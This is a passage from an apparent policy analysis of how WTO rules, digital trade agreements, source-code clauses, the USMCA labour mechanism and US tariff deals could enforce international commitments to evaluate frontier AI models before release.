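The members of an AI agreement could base penalties on something other than lost trade. For banned export subsidies, the WTO allows "appropriate countermeasures", and in 2002 arbitrators let the EU withdraw benefits worth about 4 billion dollars a year because of American tax breaks for exporters. They based the amount on the size of the subsidy and did not require the EU to prove an equal loss of trade. An AI agreement might base the penalty on the revenue from an untested model. But governments with large developers would have to accept the risk of such penalties in advance, and the United States would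 have the most at risk.

### The security exception

Both the GATT and the GATS contain a security exception, which lets a member set aside its obligations in order to protect its essential security interests. The exception covers action on nuclear materials, on military supplies, and in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". It allows action that a member "considers necessary", and the United States has long argued that this wording lets each government decide for itself whether the exception applies.

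Panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel hearing a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit decided it could check whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict or a similarly serious crisis, and ruled for Russia because relations with Ukraine had clearly reached that point. In 2020, another panel found that Saudi Arabia's broken relations with Qatar were an emergency, but that they had no plausible connection with Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts.

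The United States lost several cases in December 2022. One concerned its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Another concerned its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as made in China, which it defended by pointing to China's restrictions on freedoms in the territory. The panel did not consider the situation grave enough to be an emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed, which left the cases unresolved because the Appellate Body could not hear them.

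Governments could use the exception to protect strict AI regulation, but also to excuse breaking a commitment. A government could use it to defend export controls on chips or a ban on foreign models that it considered a military threat. China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO disputes. Ordinary rivalry over AI would probably not count as an emergency under the panels' approach. But a government could also invoke another part of the exception by arguing that a frontier model supplied its armed forces.

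A separate paragraph lets a member withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The e-commerce agreement adopts the whole security exception from both older agreements. If an AI agreement did the same, a government could refuse to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and a panel would find it hard to challenge that decision.

### What the sample commitment could gain from trade law

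The simplest way to try the sample commitment at the WTO would be a separate agreement modelled on the one for e-commerce. It would bind only the governments that accepted it, and a government could refuse, when it joined, to apply the agreement to another member. The United States and China could therefore both join without having obligations to each other under it. The agreement could cover models that companies offer commercially, but a company's purely internal use of a model is hard to describe as trade. A party could leave on 60 days' notice if the agreement copied the e-commerce withdrawal clause.

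The WTO has no inspectors, so the parties would have to watch each other and complain when they suspected a breach. A panel can ask for information and appoint experts, but it cannot enter a laboratory or demand a model's weights. It would often have to accept a government's account of how an evaluation had gone. For the 72-hour report, the parties could set up contact points like those the e-commerce agreement requires for enquiries. But a late warning would seldom reduce another party's exports, so the usual penalty would be close to zero.

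The clause that stops a release would also be hard to enforce through a dispute, because a panel would rule long after the release. A government can act much faster by keeping an unevaluated model off its own market. WTO rules already allow this if the restriction is necessary for safety and the government treats foreign and domestic models alike. An agreement that named independent evaluation as a legitimate requirement would make such a ban easier to defend in disputes between its parties.

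Trade law is more useful for the first clause. Under the TBT agreement, governments must accept the results of tests done in other countries whenever possible, as long as they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. The parties could agree on how to approve evaluators and then accept each other's evaluations. A developer would then need only one evaluation to sell its model in all their markets, which would give companies a commercial reason to support the rule. If a government refused a properly evaluated foreign model, the developer would lose sales, and the WTO's method for calculating penalties would work as intended. The parties could therefore enforce the duty to accept an evaluation more easily than the duty to carry one out.

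## AI articles and source-code clauses in digital trade agreements

Governments that cannot get all 166 WTO members to agree on a text can still negotiate trade agreements among themselves. A digital trade agreement is a trade agreement, or a chapter of one, that covers data flows, software and other digital matters. Several recent ones have an article on AI, but these articles mostly encourage cooperation, and a government that did very little would probably not be in breach. Some agreements contain a much firmer clause that stops governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write. This clause could limit how closely an evaluator examines a model, though it probably allows most of the tests that evaluators carry out today.

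### The first AI articles

Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, name the agreement that China and Mauritius signed in 2019 as one of the earliest to mention AI. It does so only in passing and contains nothing substantial about how companies develop or use AI. Kushe and Mugdha use a database run by the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific to identify the Australia-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement of 2020 as the first with a separate article on AI.

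The Australia-Singapore agreement and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) both have an AI article. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the DEPA two months before the Australia-Singapore agreement was signed, but the Australia-Singapore agreement took effect first, in December 2020. The DEPA followed in January 2021. Singapore helped write both agreements, and their AI articles are very similar.

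South Korea joined the DEPA in 2024, and China and Canada have applied. Singapore has also signed digital agreements with other partners. Its 2022 agreement with Britain has a longer AI article, which refers to risk-based regulation and industry standards but still mostly describes what the two governments consider important.

### Why the counts differ

Kushe and Mugdha found that many trade agreements since 2020 mention AI but only 18 contain provisions on it. They also cite the WTO's *World Trade Report*, which found that 2 percent of regional trade agreements and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision in October 2025.

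These figures are hard to reconcile. The WTO lists roughly 380 regional trade agreements in force, and 2 percent of 380 is about eight. Kushe and Mugdha may have counted looser provisions, or their database may include agreements the WTO does not list.

A third count is much higher because it includes agreements with provisions that could affect AI, whether or not they mention it. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a paper by Sisto and van der Marel from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, found 137 agreements with "AI-related" provisions in a database of more than 430 preferential trade agreements (PTAs) concluded between 2000 and 2022. It looked for 22 types of provision, including bans on customs duties for electronic transmissions, rules on personal data and protection for trade secrets.

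| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kushe and Mugdha | Agreements with provisions on AI, beyond a mere mention | 18 agreements |
| WTO | Regional trade and digital economy agreements with an explicit AI provision | 2 percent |
| Sisto and van der Marel | Agreements with any of 22 types of provision that could affect AI | 137 agreements |

Either of the two lower figures is a better count of promises about AI itself. Both are still poor measures of safety commitments, because an agreement counts even if its AI article only encourages companies to use the technology.

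### What two AI articles require

The effect of an AI article depends largely on its verbs. Article 31 of the Australia-Singapore agreement and Article 8.2 of the DEPA use three main phrasings.

| Wording | Legal effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The parties "recognise" | No duty to act | Both articles recognise the importance of frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI |
| The parties "shall endeavour to" | A duty to try | DEPA members must try to promote the adoption of such frameworks |
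| The parties "shall cooperate" | A duty to do something, with a wide choice of means | Australia and Singapore must cooperate by sharing research and industry practices, among other things |

"Shall" normally creates an obligation, but "shall endeavour" only obliges governments to try, so the database that Sisto and van der Marel used classifies it as non-binding. A government could probably meet the DEPA's standard by publishing voluntary guidance for companies, as Singapore did in 2019, before either agreement existed.

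The duty to cooperate in the Australia-Singapore agreement is somewhat firmer, but the two governments need only cooperate in line with their own policies, and they set no deadline or minimum. Australia could share one paper on AI governance and say it had met this duty. Neither article requires a government to test a model, and neither mentions incidents.

The DEPA has a dispute procedure with mediation and arbitration. An annex excludes four articles from it, including those on cross-border data flows and on where companies must keep their computers. The AI article is still covered, so a member could in principle take another to arbitration over it. Governments seem to have excluded the articles they might have lost a case over and left in the AI article, which almost certainly won't lead to a loss.

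The Australia-Singapore article is part of the two countries' wider free trade agreement, which has its own dispute procedure. If negotiators wrote a firm duty on AI into such an agreement, the winner of a dispute could withdraw trade benefits from the loser. The DEPA does not lower tariffs, so the winner of a dispute under it would have much less to withdraw.

### The ASEAN agreement

Ministers from all 11 member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. Officials had settled the last open questions there between 27 and 29 May (ASEAN, 2026). *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and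 AI, and replaces a 2019 e-commerce agreement.

The agreement is not yet in force. Singapore's trade ministry said that it would take effect 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027. This may be optimistic, because a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March that the text would go through domestic approval in the ASEAN countries, including ratification by the Philippines. *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (蕃新聞, 2026) reported that, by the day after the signing, no source had published the text, the ratification procedure or a date of entry into force, although the Singaporean ministry had given the 180 days.

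Nobody outside the governments can say for certain what the members must do about AI without the final wording. Before the signing, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), expected AI rules based on principles, with cooperation on training and skills instead of enforceable standards, because most members have no AI regulation. It also expected protection for source code, with a national security exception that a government could use without facing a dispute. JETRO compared this protection to the one in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade agreement, but that agreement only lists source code as a subject for future discussion.

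The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* also expected the agreement to rely more on coordination than on formal dispute settlement. Members that are ready can start an initiative, and the others can join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. His examples of early projects were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. Singapore, which has an AI safety institute, could use this flexibility to start joint model testing with one or two neighbours, but the government has not announced such a plan.

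### Whether soft wording has any effect

Trade economists have usually assumed that only enforceable provisions increase trade. Sisto and van der Marel tested this assumption on their 137 agreements, which contain 537 provisions, about 40 percent of them non-binding. They took trade data for 1995 to 2020 and selected the industries in which an above-median share of European firms used AI. They then estimated a gravity model, the standard tool for measuring how trade agreements affect trade between pairs of countries. In simplified form, it is:

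trade = exp(a + b × agreement + c × depth + fixed effects) × error

"Agreement" shows whether two countries have an agreement with such provisions in a given year, and "depth" rises from 0 to 1 as the agreement covers more of them. The fixed effects remove influences such as a boom in one country, the distance between the two and the general trend in their trade. The coefficient c shows whether countries with deeper provisions trade more, after accounting for the other influences.

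They estimated the model separately for binding and non-binding provisions. Binding provisions were associated with 13.2 percent more trade in the AI-intensive industries, and non-binding provisions with 11.8 percent more. The binding provisions that seemed to increase trade were those on customs duties and data protection. Among the non-binding provisions, those on data flows and on newer subjects, such as common standards and data sharing, had a positive effect.

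The evidence is fairly weak. Both main estimates are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. They stayed about the same size when the researchers used data from every fourth year, but were no longer significant when they added the depth of provisions in earlier or later years to the analysis. Many agreements also contain both kinds of provision, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

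The study's estimates almost entirely reflect older rules on data and digital goods rather than AI articles, because its trade data end in 2020. The Australia-Singapore agreement took effect in December 2020 and the DEPA in 2021. Non-binding provisions may still help companies trade by showing them that two governments intend to keep their rules compatible. But more trade in AI services does not show that the models are safer, and it could mean that untested models reach more customers.

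### What source-code clauses prohibit

Source-code clauses specify what a government "shall not" do, so a breach is much easier to prove. They became common after the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed in 2016 and left in 2017. The other 11 countries kept the clause in their revised agreement, the CPTPP, which Britain has since joined. The United States put a different version in its agreement with Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, and a similar version in its agreement with Japan.

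Both versions prohibit a government from requiring access to software's source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using it. They protect only software owned by a person or company from another party to the agreement, so a government can still demand source code from domestic developers.

| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| What a government may not demand | Source code | Source code and algorithms expressed in it |
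| Which software the clause protects | Mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure | All software |
| What regulators may still do | Require changes to the code so that the software complies with the law | Require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure |

The USMCA protects more software than the CPTPP, but it gives regulators a clear way to obtain code. Under the CPTPP, a regulator can order a company to change its code but has no express right to read it. To read the code, the regulator could rely on a general exception, taken from the WTO's services agreement, for measures necessary to protect human life or public order. Both agreements also let a government do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests. Unlike the WTO's security exception, this one is not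 limited to particular situations, so its use would be harder for another government to challenge.

### What an evaluator could still ask for

An evaluator does not need source code for the most common tests, which involve giving a model questions or tasks and studying what it does. Either agreement would allow a government to make access for these tests a condition of sale. The government could also demand the developer's own test results, because a report on how a model behaves is not source code.

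Model weights are a less certain case. Kushe and Mugdha note that existing clauses do not mention them. Source code is text written in a programming language, whereas weights are numbers produced by training. A company might argue that weights are an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as a sequence of steps for solving a problem. But the agreement's clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and developers normally store weights in separate files. A government could probably require access to the weights, although no panel seems to have ruled on this.

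Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems they could find with access to its weights, its code and information about its training. Code also matters for AI agents because ordinary software controls which tools an agent can use and when it must ask for permission. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The EU has no trade agreement with the United States that contains a source-code clause, so American developers could not use one to resist such a request.

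Under the USMCA, the result could depend on the word "specific". If Canada required the code of every foreign model above a threshold, a developer could object that this was a general condition of sale, not a specific examination. Canada could answer that it was examining each named model separately. The exception also refers to regulatory bodies and courts, so a private evaluator would have a stronger case if it worked on behalf of a regulator.

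### Critics and defenders of the clauses

Critics worry that governments are giving up powers before they know how they will need to regulate AI. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that a source-code clause in the WTO's e-commerce talks could restrict the EU's ability to open AI systems to outside scrutiny. Exceptions give limited protection, because a government that relies on one has to defend its measure and cannot be sure of winning. A small country may drop a rule after a warning from a larger trading partner, without any panel hearing the case.

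Defenders of source-code clauses worry about governments that demand code to copy it or to find weaknesses they can exploit. In 2014 China adopted rules that would have required foreign suppliers of computer equipment to banks to hand over their source code, but it suspended the rules the next year after foreign governments and companies objected. AI developers have even more reason to fear theft, since their code may contain training methods that were expensive to discover. They may also be more willing to offer their best models in countries that have promised not to demand their code.

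The US government promoted source-code clauses for years, but in October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for them at the WTO to give Congress room to regulate technology companies. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, called the decision a win for China. The e-commerce agreement that the other countries finished in 2024 has no source-code clause.

Careful drafting can meet most of the concerns on both sides. The EU's 2023 agreement with New Zealand protects source code but lets regulators and certification bodies obtain it, before or after a sale, to check whether software complies with the law. Wording like this could let a government require an examination before release while still obliging it to protect the developer's secrets. Negotiators wrote the CPTPP clause with ordinary software in mind, and its members could add a similar exception.

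### Kushe and Mugdha's case for trade agreements

Kushe and Mugdha, two lawyers, argue that free trade agreements are currently "the only viable mechanism" for harmonising AI regulation. They reason that a single member can block progress at the WTO, that UN texts lack force and that the United States, the EU and China regulate AI in very different ways. Pairs of countries could try out enforceable rules that others could later copy in a global agreement.

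Their proposal would change existing agreements in several ways:

- **Definitions.** The parties would define terms such as "foundational model" and "high-risk AI system", and a joint committee could update the technical annexes.
- **Timelines.** Each promise to "endeavour" would come with a schedule for turning it into a binding duty.
- **A standing committee.** A Committee on AI and Digital Trust would interpret the provisions, update the annexes and carry out joint audits where necessary.
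- **Incidents.** The parties would have to notify each other of AI safety incidents and serious failures that might cross borders.
- **Access to information.** High-risk systems would come with audit logs and summaries of their behaviour that the other party could see.

A timeline is especially useful. Governments often accept soft wording because they don't yet know what a reasonable rule would look like, and a date for the next negotiation stops them from leaving the wording soft indefinitely. The committee would also let them change a computation threshold without ratifying a new treaty.

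The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, so the claim that no other route is viable was already too strong in December 2025. The interim arrangement on e-commerce at the WTO has since made that claim harder to defend.

Membership is a larger problem. The United States and China have no free trade agreement with each other, and neither belongs to the DEPA or the CPTPP, though China has applied to join both. Two countries without frontier developers could agree to regulate the models sold in their markets, but a developer might delay releasing its models there. A large group of countries would have more influence, but building one from bilateral agreements is slow. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to connect every pair, and each pair might define a high-risk system differently. Companies would then face more of the conflicting rules that Kushe and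 Mugdha want to reduce.

Trade negotiators also rarely know much about testing AI models. Their usual task is to remove obstacles to trade, and they might treat a safety test as one. Trade law has relied on outside experts before. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health refers to the standards of three specialised bodies, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food. An AI agreement could similarly refer to methods from the international network of AI safety institutes, but the institutes would first have to agree on them.

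Recognising another country's tests takes time as well. In 1998, the United States and the EU signed an agreement that was meant to let them rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. Their regulators only began doing so in 2017, after the two sides revised the terms and started assessing each other's inspectors in detail. Governments have much less experience evaluating AI models than inspecting factories.

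States without frontier developers would also want other things from an agreement, so Kushe and Mugdha propose access to computing power, high-quality data and jointly developed models, as well as advance notice of new export controls on chips. These offers might persuade a developing country to accept safety rules, but they would have to come from the country with the chips. The US government put its November chip rule into effect three days after releasing it, and is unlikely to agree to long notice periods in a trade agreement.

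### The sample commitment in a digital trade agreement

Existing AI articles require almost nothing that the sample commitment would. A DEPA member could cite its promise to promote safe AI as a reason to test models, but another member that tested none would not be in breach. To require testing, the members would have to amend the agreement or add a new one to it.

The DEPA might be a reasonable place to start, because South Korea and Singapore both have AI safety institutes. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, already places safety duties on developers of models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the sample commitment. An amendment would also bind Chile and New Zealand, unless the members agreed that some could join later, as in the ASEAN agreement. The amendment would cover models that companies offer commercially, but probably not military systems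 or models that companies use only internally.

Under the first clause, each member would require an independent evaluation and, as in the WTO version, accept evaluations done in the other member countries. The members would also need to state that an evaluator can see weights, test records and, where necessary, source code. Kushe and Mugdha's proposed clarification of source-code clauses covers information on energy use, security architecture and resilience, so it would have to be broadened to guarantee this access.

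The third clause would let each member keep an unevaluated model off its own market, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from releasing the model elsewhere. The clause would work better for models that companies run in their own data centres than for models with published weights, because a government could order the company running a model to block local customers.

A joint committee could receive the 72-hour reports and keep the definition of a serious incident up to date. It would also be well suited to checking whether members were carrying out evaluations, as long as it included safety institute staff as well as trade officials.

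A member that failed to require an evaluation could face arbitration, but the other members would have few benefits to withdraw under the DEPA. A wider trade agreement would give them tariff concessions to withdraw, but, as at the WTO, they would need either a penalty that did not depend on lost trade or a special procedure like the USMCA's for labour rights.

Members can leave either the DEPA or the CPTPP on six months' notice. A government would lose little by leaving the DEPA, but if it left the CPTPP, its exporters would also lose lower tariffs. A government that wanted to escape an AI promise in the CPTPP would therefore face opposition from its own farmers and manufacturers, who had no interest in AI.

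## Trade deals enforced by tariffs

A government that wins an ordinary trade dispute may wait years before it can withdraw trade benefits from the other side, but some deals let one party act much sooner. The labour procedure in the United States' agreement with Mexico and Canada (USMCA) can put a single factory's exports at risk within weeks of a complaint. Trade deals the United States has negotiated since 2025 let it raise tariffs on a whole country without a dispute panel's approval. Either method could help enforce a commitment on AI, at least against a country that sells a lot to the United States. But most frontier developers are American, and the US government has often used tariff threats to oppose other countries' digital rules.

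### How a labour complaint proceeds

Under the USMCA's rapid-response mechanism, the United States and Mexico can act against a workplace that denies its workers the right to form a union or bargain collectively. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) outlines the procedure in USTR's *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism*. With the deadlines from the agreement itself, an American complaint about a Mexican factory has these stages:

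1. **Petition.** Anyone with an interest, usually a union, can petition the US government. A committee led by the trade representative and the labour secretary has 30 days to review the evidence.
2. **Request for review.** If the evidence is credible, the United States asks Mexico to investigate. It can also stop settling the final customs duties on the factory's goods, so importers don't know whether they will owe more later.
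3. **Repair.** Mexico has ten days to say whether it will investigate and 45 days to do so. If it finds a violation, the two governments try to agree on a plan and a deadline for putting things right.
4. **Panel and inspection.** If Mexico refuses to investigate or the governments disagree, the United States can ask for a panel of three people, who can seek to inspect the factory before they rule.
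5. **Penalty.** If the panel finds a violation, the United States can take away the factory's tariff benefits. A statute reproduced by congress.wiki lets the trade representative have customs refuse the goods, or release them only after the importer pays duties and any penalty. Under the agreement, refusing entry is for repeat offenders.

The mechanism is fast largely because of its second stage. In April 2026, for example, the United States stopped settling duties on latex balloons from a factory in Guadalajara when it asked Mexico to investigate, according to USTR's *United States Seeks Mexico's Review of Alleged Denial of Workers' Rights* (2026). This gave American buyers a reason to ask the company about the allegation before anyone had established a violation.

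### What the mechanism has achieved

The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* counts 37 American cases at 36 workplaces between July 2020 and June 2025. More have followed, including one at a Newmont mine in June 2026 (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026) and two in November.

A case at Goodyear's tyre factory in San Luis Potosí shows the usual course. The company had not applied an agreement on pay and conditions that covers Mexico's whole rubber industry. In May 2023 the United States asked Mexico to review the factory, and in July the two governments agreed on a plan. Goodyear carried it out, and in February 2024 USTR closed the case and told the Treasury to resume settling duties, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. and Mexico Successfully Resolve Labor Violations at Tire Facility*. The case closed a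 little under nine months after the request, without going to a panel.

Other cases have been faster or slower. The first, at a General Motors factory, took about four months in 2021. According to Wallace (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, unions filed petitions at four workplaces between October 2024 and July 2025, and the two governments took until February 2026 to agree on a plan for them, 16 months after the earliest petition.

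In one settlement, at least 154 dismissed workers received more than $600,000 in back pay, according to USTR (2024). But Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, quoted by the American Economic Liberties Project, said the cases had not significantly changed conditions for the Mexican working class. The procedure handles one workplace at a time, so it can help the workers in a given case but will not reach most workplaces.

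Panels have ruled less often. Mexico won the first ruling, about the San Martín mine, in 2024. *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision* (2024) explains that the panel agreed the mechanism covered the mine, because its products competed with American ones in Mexico. The United States lost because the dispute predated Mexico's labour reforms and fell under the country's old law. The United States has since won twice, most recently in March 2026 over the Camino Rojo mine, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2026).

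### What would take the place of the factory

An AI version of the mechanism would need something specific to investigate and penalise. There are three candidates.

| Target | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It decides whether to have its models tested | A penalty could also hit models that had passed their tests |
| Data centre | It stays in one place, and inspectors can visit it | The developer can move the model to another one, and other customers would suffer |
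| Model | The breach concerns a particular model | The developer can alter it slightly and release it under a new name |

It would probably be best to target the model first, and the developer only if it broke the rule again. Under the labour mechanism, the United States can similarly extend penalties to other factories with the same owner after a repeated violation.

The right to petition would also be useful, because a developer's employees would know whether an evaluator had examined a model, just as factory workers know when their employer has rigged a union vote. Foreign governments would find out much later, if at all. The Paris Call's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers could support such a procedure if a foreign government could act on what employees reported.

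The penalty is harder to copy for AI because a model reaches its users over the internet, so customs officers can't hold it at the border as they can tyres. The USMCA also bans customs duties on digital products that companies send electronically, so a tariff on model downloads would break the agreement. The labour mechanism does cover services, and the United States first used it against a service company in August 2023, when it asked Mexico to review the treatment of pilots at a cargo airline (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Air Cargo Is Latest Target of U.S. Complaints Under USMCA*). For AI, a government could fine the developer's local subsidiary or order cloud companies to stop offering the model, but neither would do much to stop people using a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

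In practice, the mechanism also applies only to Mexico. Negotiators developed it to address Mexican workers' rights, according to Bown and Claussen (2024) in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Advancing worker-centred trade in the 2026 CUSMA review* notes that a complaint about a workplace in the United States or Canada is possible only if the employer is violating an enforced order of the national labour board.

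An AI mechanism would have to work in the opposite direction, because most complaints would concern American companies. If the United States insisted on a similar condition, a complaint could start only after an American authority had ordered a developer to have a model evaluated. Such an order is unlikely because no federal law requires independent evaluation before release. Mexico accepted the labour mechanism to keep its access to the American market, but neither Mexico nor Canada has comparable power over the United States.

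### What Malaysia promised for a lower tariff

In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world and invited countries to negotiate lower rates. Malaysia signed one of the resulting deals on 26 October 2025. Under the deal, Malaysian exports would have faced a tariff of 19 percent instead of 24 percent, with no tariff on 1,711 kinds of product, according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry described the agreement as a defence against unilateral American tariffs rather than an ordinary free trade agreement.

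Most of the duties fall on Malaysia. The text, published as the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), contains several clauses that could affect AI:

- **Export controls.** Malaysia must use its own regulatory process to match every export control that the United States has imposed unilaterally, and must keep Malaysian companies from undercutting those controls (Article 5.2).
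- **Digital rules.** Malaysia must not discriminate against American digital services (Article 3.2), although a footnote confirms its right to regulate in the public interest.
- **Access to technology.** Malaysia may not make American companies hand over or provide access to "a particular technology", source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business (Article 3.4).
- **Other agreements.** Malaysia must consult the United States before entering into a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" (Article 3.3). If it signs a bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement that does so, and consultations fail, the United States may end the deal and bring back the original tariff (Article 5.3).

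The clause on access to technology could seriously obstruct safety testing. Ordinary source-code clauses probably do not cover a model's weights, but this one also covers "other proprietary knowledge", which probably includes them. The article lets regulators demand source code and algorithms for a specific investigation but does not mention weights. If Malaysia required every developer to give an evaluator access to its model before release, an American company could object that this was a condition of doing business. Malaysia could cite its right to regulate, but the footnote confirming that right is attached to a different article.

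The clauses on other agreements, which leave "essential U.S. interests" undefined, could also discourage Malaysia from joining an AI agreement that Washington disliked. A safety treaty that offered no trade benefits would probably fall outside both clauses, but a digital trade agreement with China that included AI tests might not.

The agreement has no panel to settle disputes. Under Article 7.4, a party that thinks the other has not complied may act under its own law, but should consult the other first "when practicable". A party can also impose new tariffs for reasons of security or unfair trade even if the other has complied. Either party can leave on 180 days' notice.

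The export-control clause shows how these deals can help a country enforce its own rules abroad. American chip rules already apply in Malaysia, but American officials depend on suppliers and data centres to tell them about breaches. A matching Malaysian law would let local inspectors and courts enforce the rules too. A future deal could use the same wording to require a partner to match American AI safety testing rules, if the United States adopted any.

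### What the courts did to the threat

The original tariffs rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond quickly to a foreign emergency. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. The government had to begin refunding about $166 billion, according to National Law Review's *US Tariff Update* (2026). The penalty in Article 5.3 of Malaysia's agreement also lost its legal basis, because it refers to the tariff that the court struck down.

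Trump announced a replacement the same day. He used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days when the country has a serious balance-of-payments problem, and set the rate at 10 percent for most imports from every country. In May a trade court found this tariff unlawful as well. Mondaq's *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026) explains that the court did not consider an ordinary trade deficit to be the kind of problem Congress had meant. The court blocked the tariff only for two importers and the state of Washington, so other importers kept paying it while the government appealed. The tariff was due to expire on 24 July.

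The deals lost much of their value once countries with and without one faced the same 10 percent tariff. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in March that his country's agreement was "null and void". Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026) quotes Ajay Srivastava of the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, asking why governments would keep costly concessions when they faced the same tariff without a deal and the pressure continued anyway.

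The United States then used Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce, but only after an investigation. By late July the United States had imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent over forced labour. On 25 November USTR proposed a second set of tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. It could impose them soon after hearings that begin on 25 January 2027.

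The proposals include an explicit penalty for governments that do not keep their promises. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) lists two rates for most economies that have a deal, and the higher one would apply if USTR found their commitments unsatisfactory:

| Economy | Proposed rate | Rate if commitments are unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15% | Up to 20% |
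| Japan | Up to 15% | Up to 20% |
| South Korea | Up to 15% | Up to 25% |
| Malaysia | Up to 18% | Up to 25% |

Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) reads these rates as including the forced-labour tariffs. On that reading, the tariff on Malaysian goods would rise by up to 8 percentage points. Crowell & Moring warns that the official notices do not explain the calculation.

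Malaysia now wants the benefit of the agreement its minister had declared dead. Johari told reporters in November that Malaysia had been the first to sign and that the United States had "promised us a 19% tariff rate", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to contest the proposal. In July the minister had promised to consult members of parliament before a decision on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). The agreement was still unratified in late November, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. It is therefore not in force, and it affects tariffs only as far as the two governments choose to refer to it.

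The president can no longer use emergency powers to raise a tariff within days of a country breaching an AI commitment. Section 301, which is now used instead, is slower. USTR opened its investigation into excess capacity in March and took more than eight months just to propose rates, and a dangerous model could spread widely in that time. But a tariff that follows an investigation is more likely to survive in court, so partners have more reason to take it seriously. The United States would have a stronger case if the AI commitment were part of a trade agreement, because breach of such an agreement is a ground for action under Section 301.

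Tariffs can also damage the cooperation they are meant to produce. *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the proposed tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve global excess capacity. The United States would have a similar problem with AI if it penalised the countries whose evaluators and incident reports it needed.

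### Tariff threats against digital rules

The United States has used the same pressure to weaken regulation. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The United States could therefore use access to chips both to reward a country for testing AI models and to punish it for regulating the companies that make them.

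The European Union has been the main target. In April 2025 the US mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, Bloomberg reported. The Commission published the code in July, and the AI Act's duties on these models took effect in August as planned. In a joint statement on trade that month, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that this did not put EU digital laws up for negotiation.

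The objections continued after the deal. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail. In December, after the EU had fined the social network X, USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It listed Mistral among the European companies that operated freely in the United States.

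It is hard to say how much the EU has given up. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone some of the AI Act's duties, but these concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and the main duties on frontier developers stayed in place. American pressure may have made a delay easier to agree on, but European companies and several governments had also asked for one.

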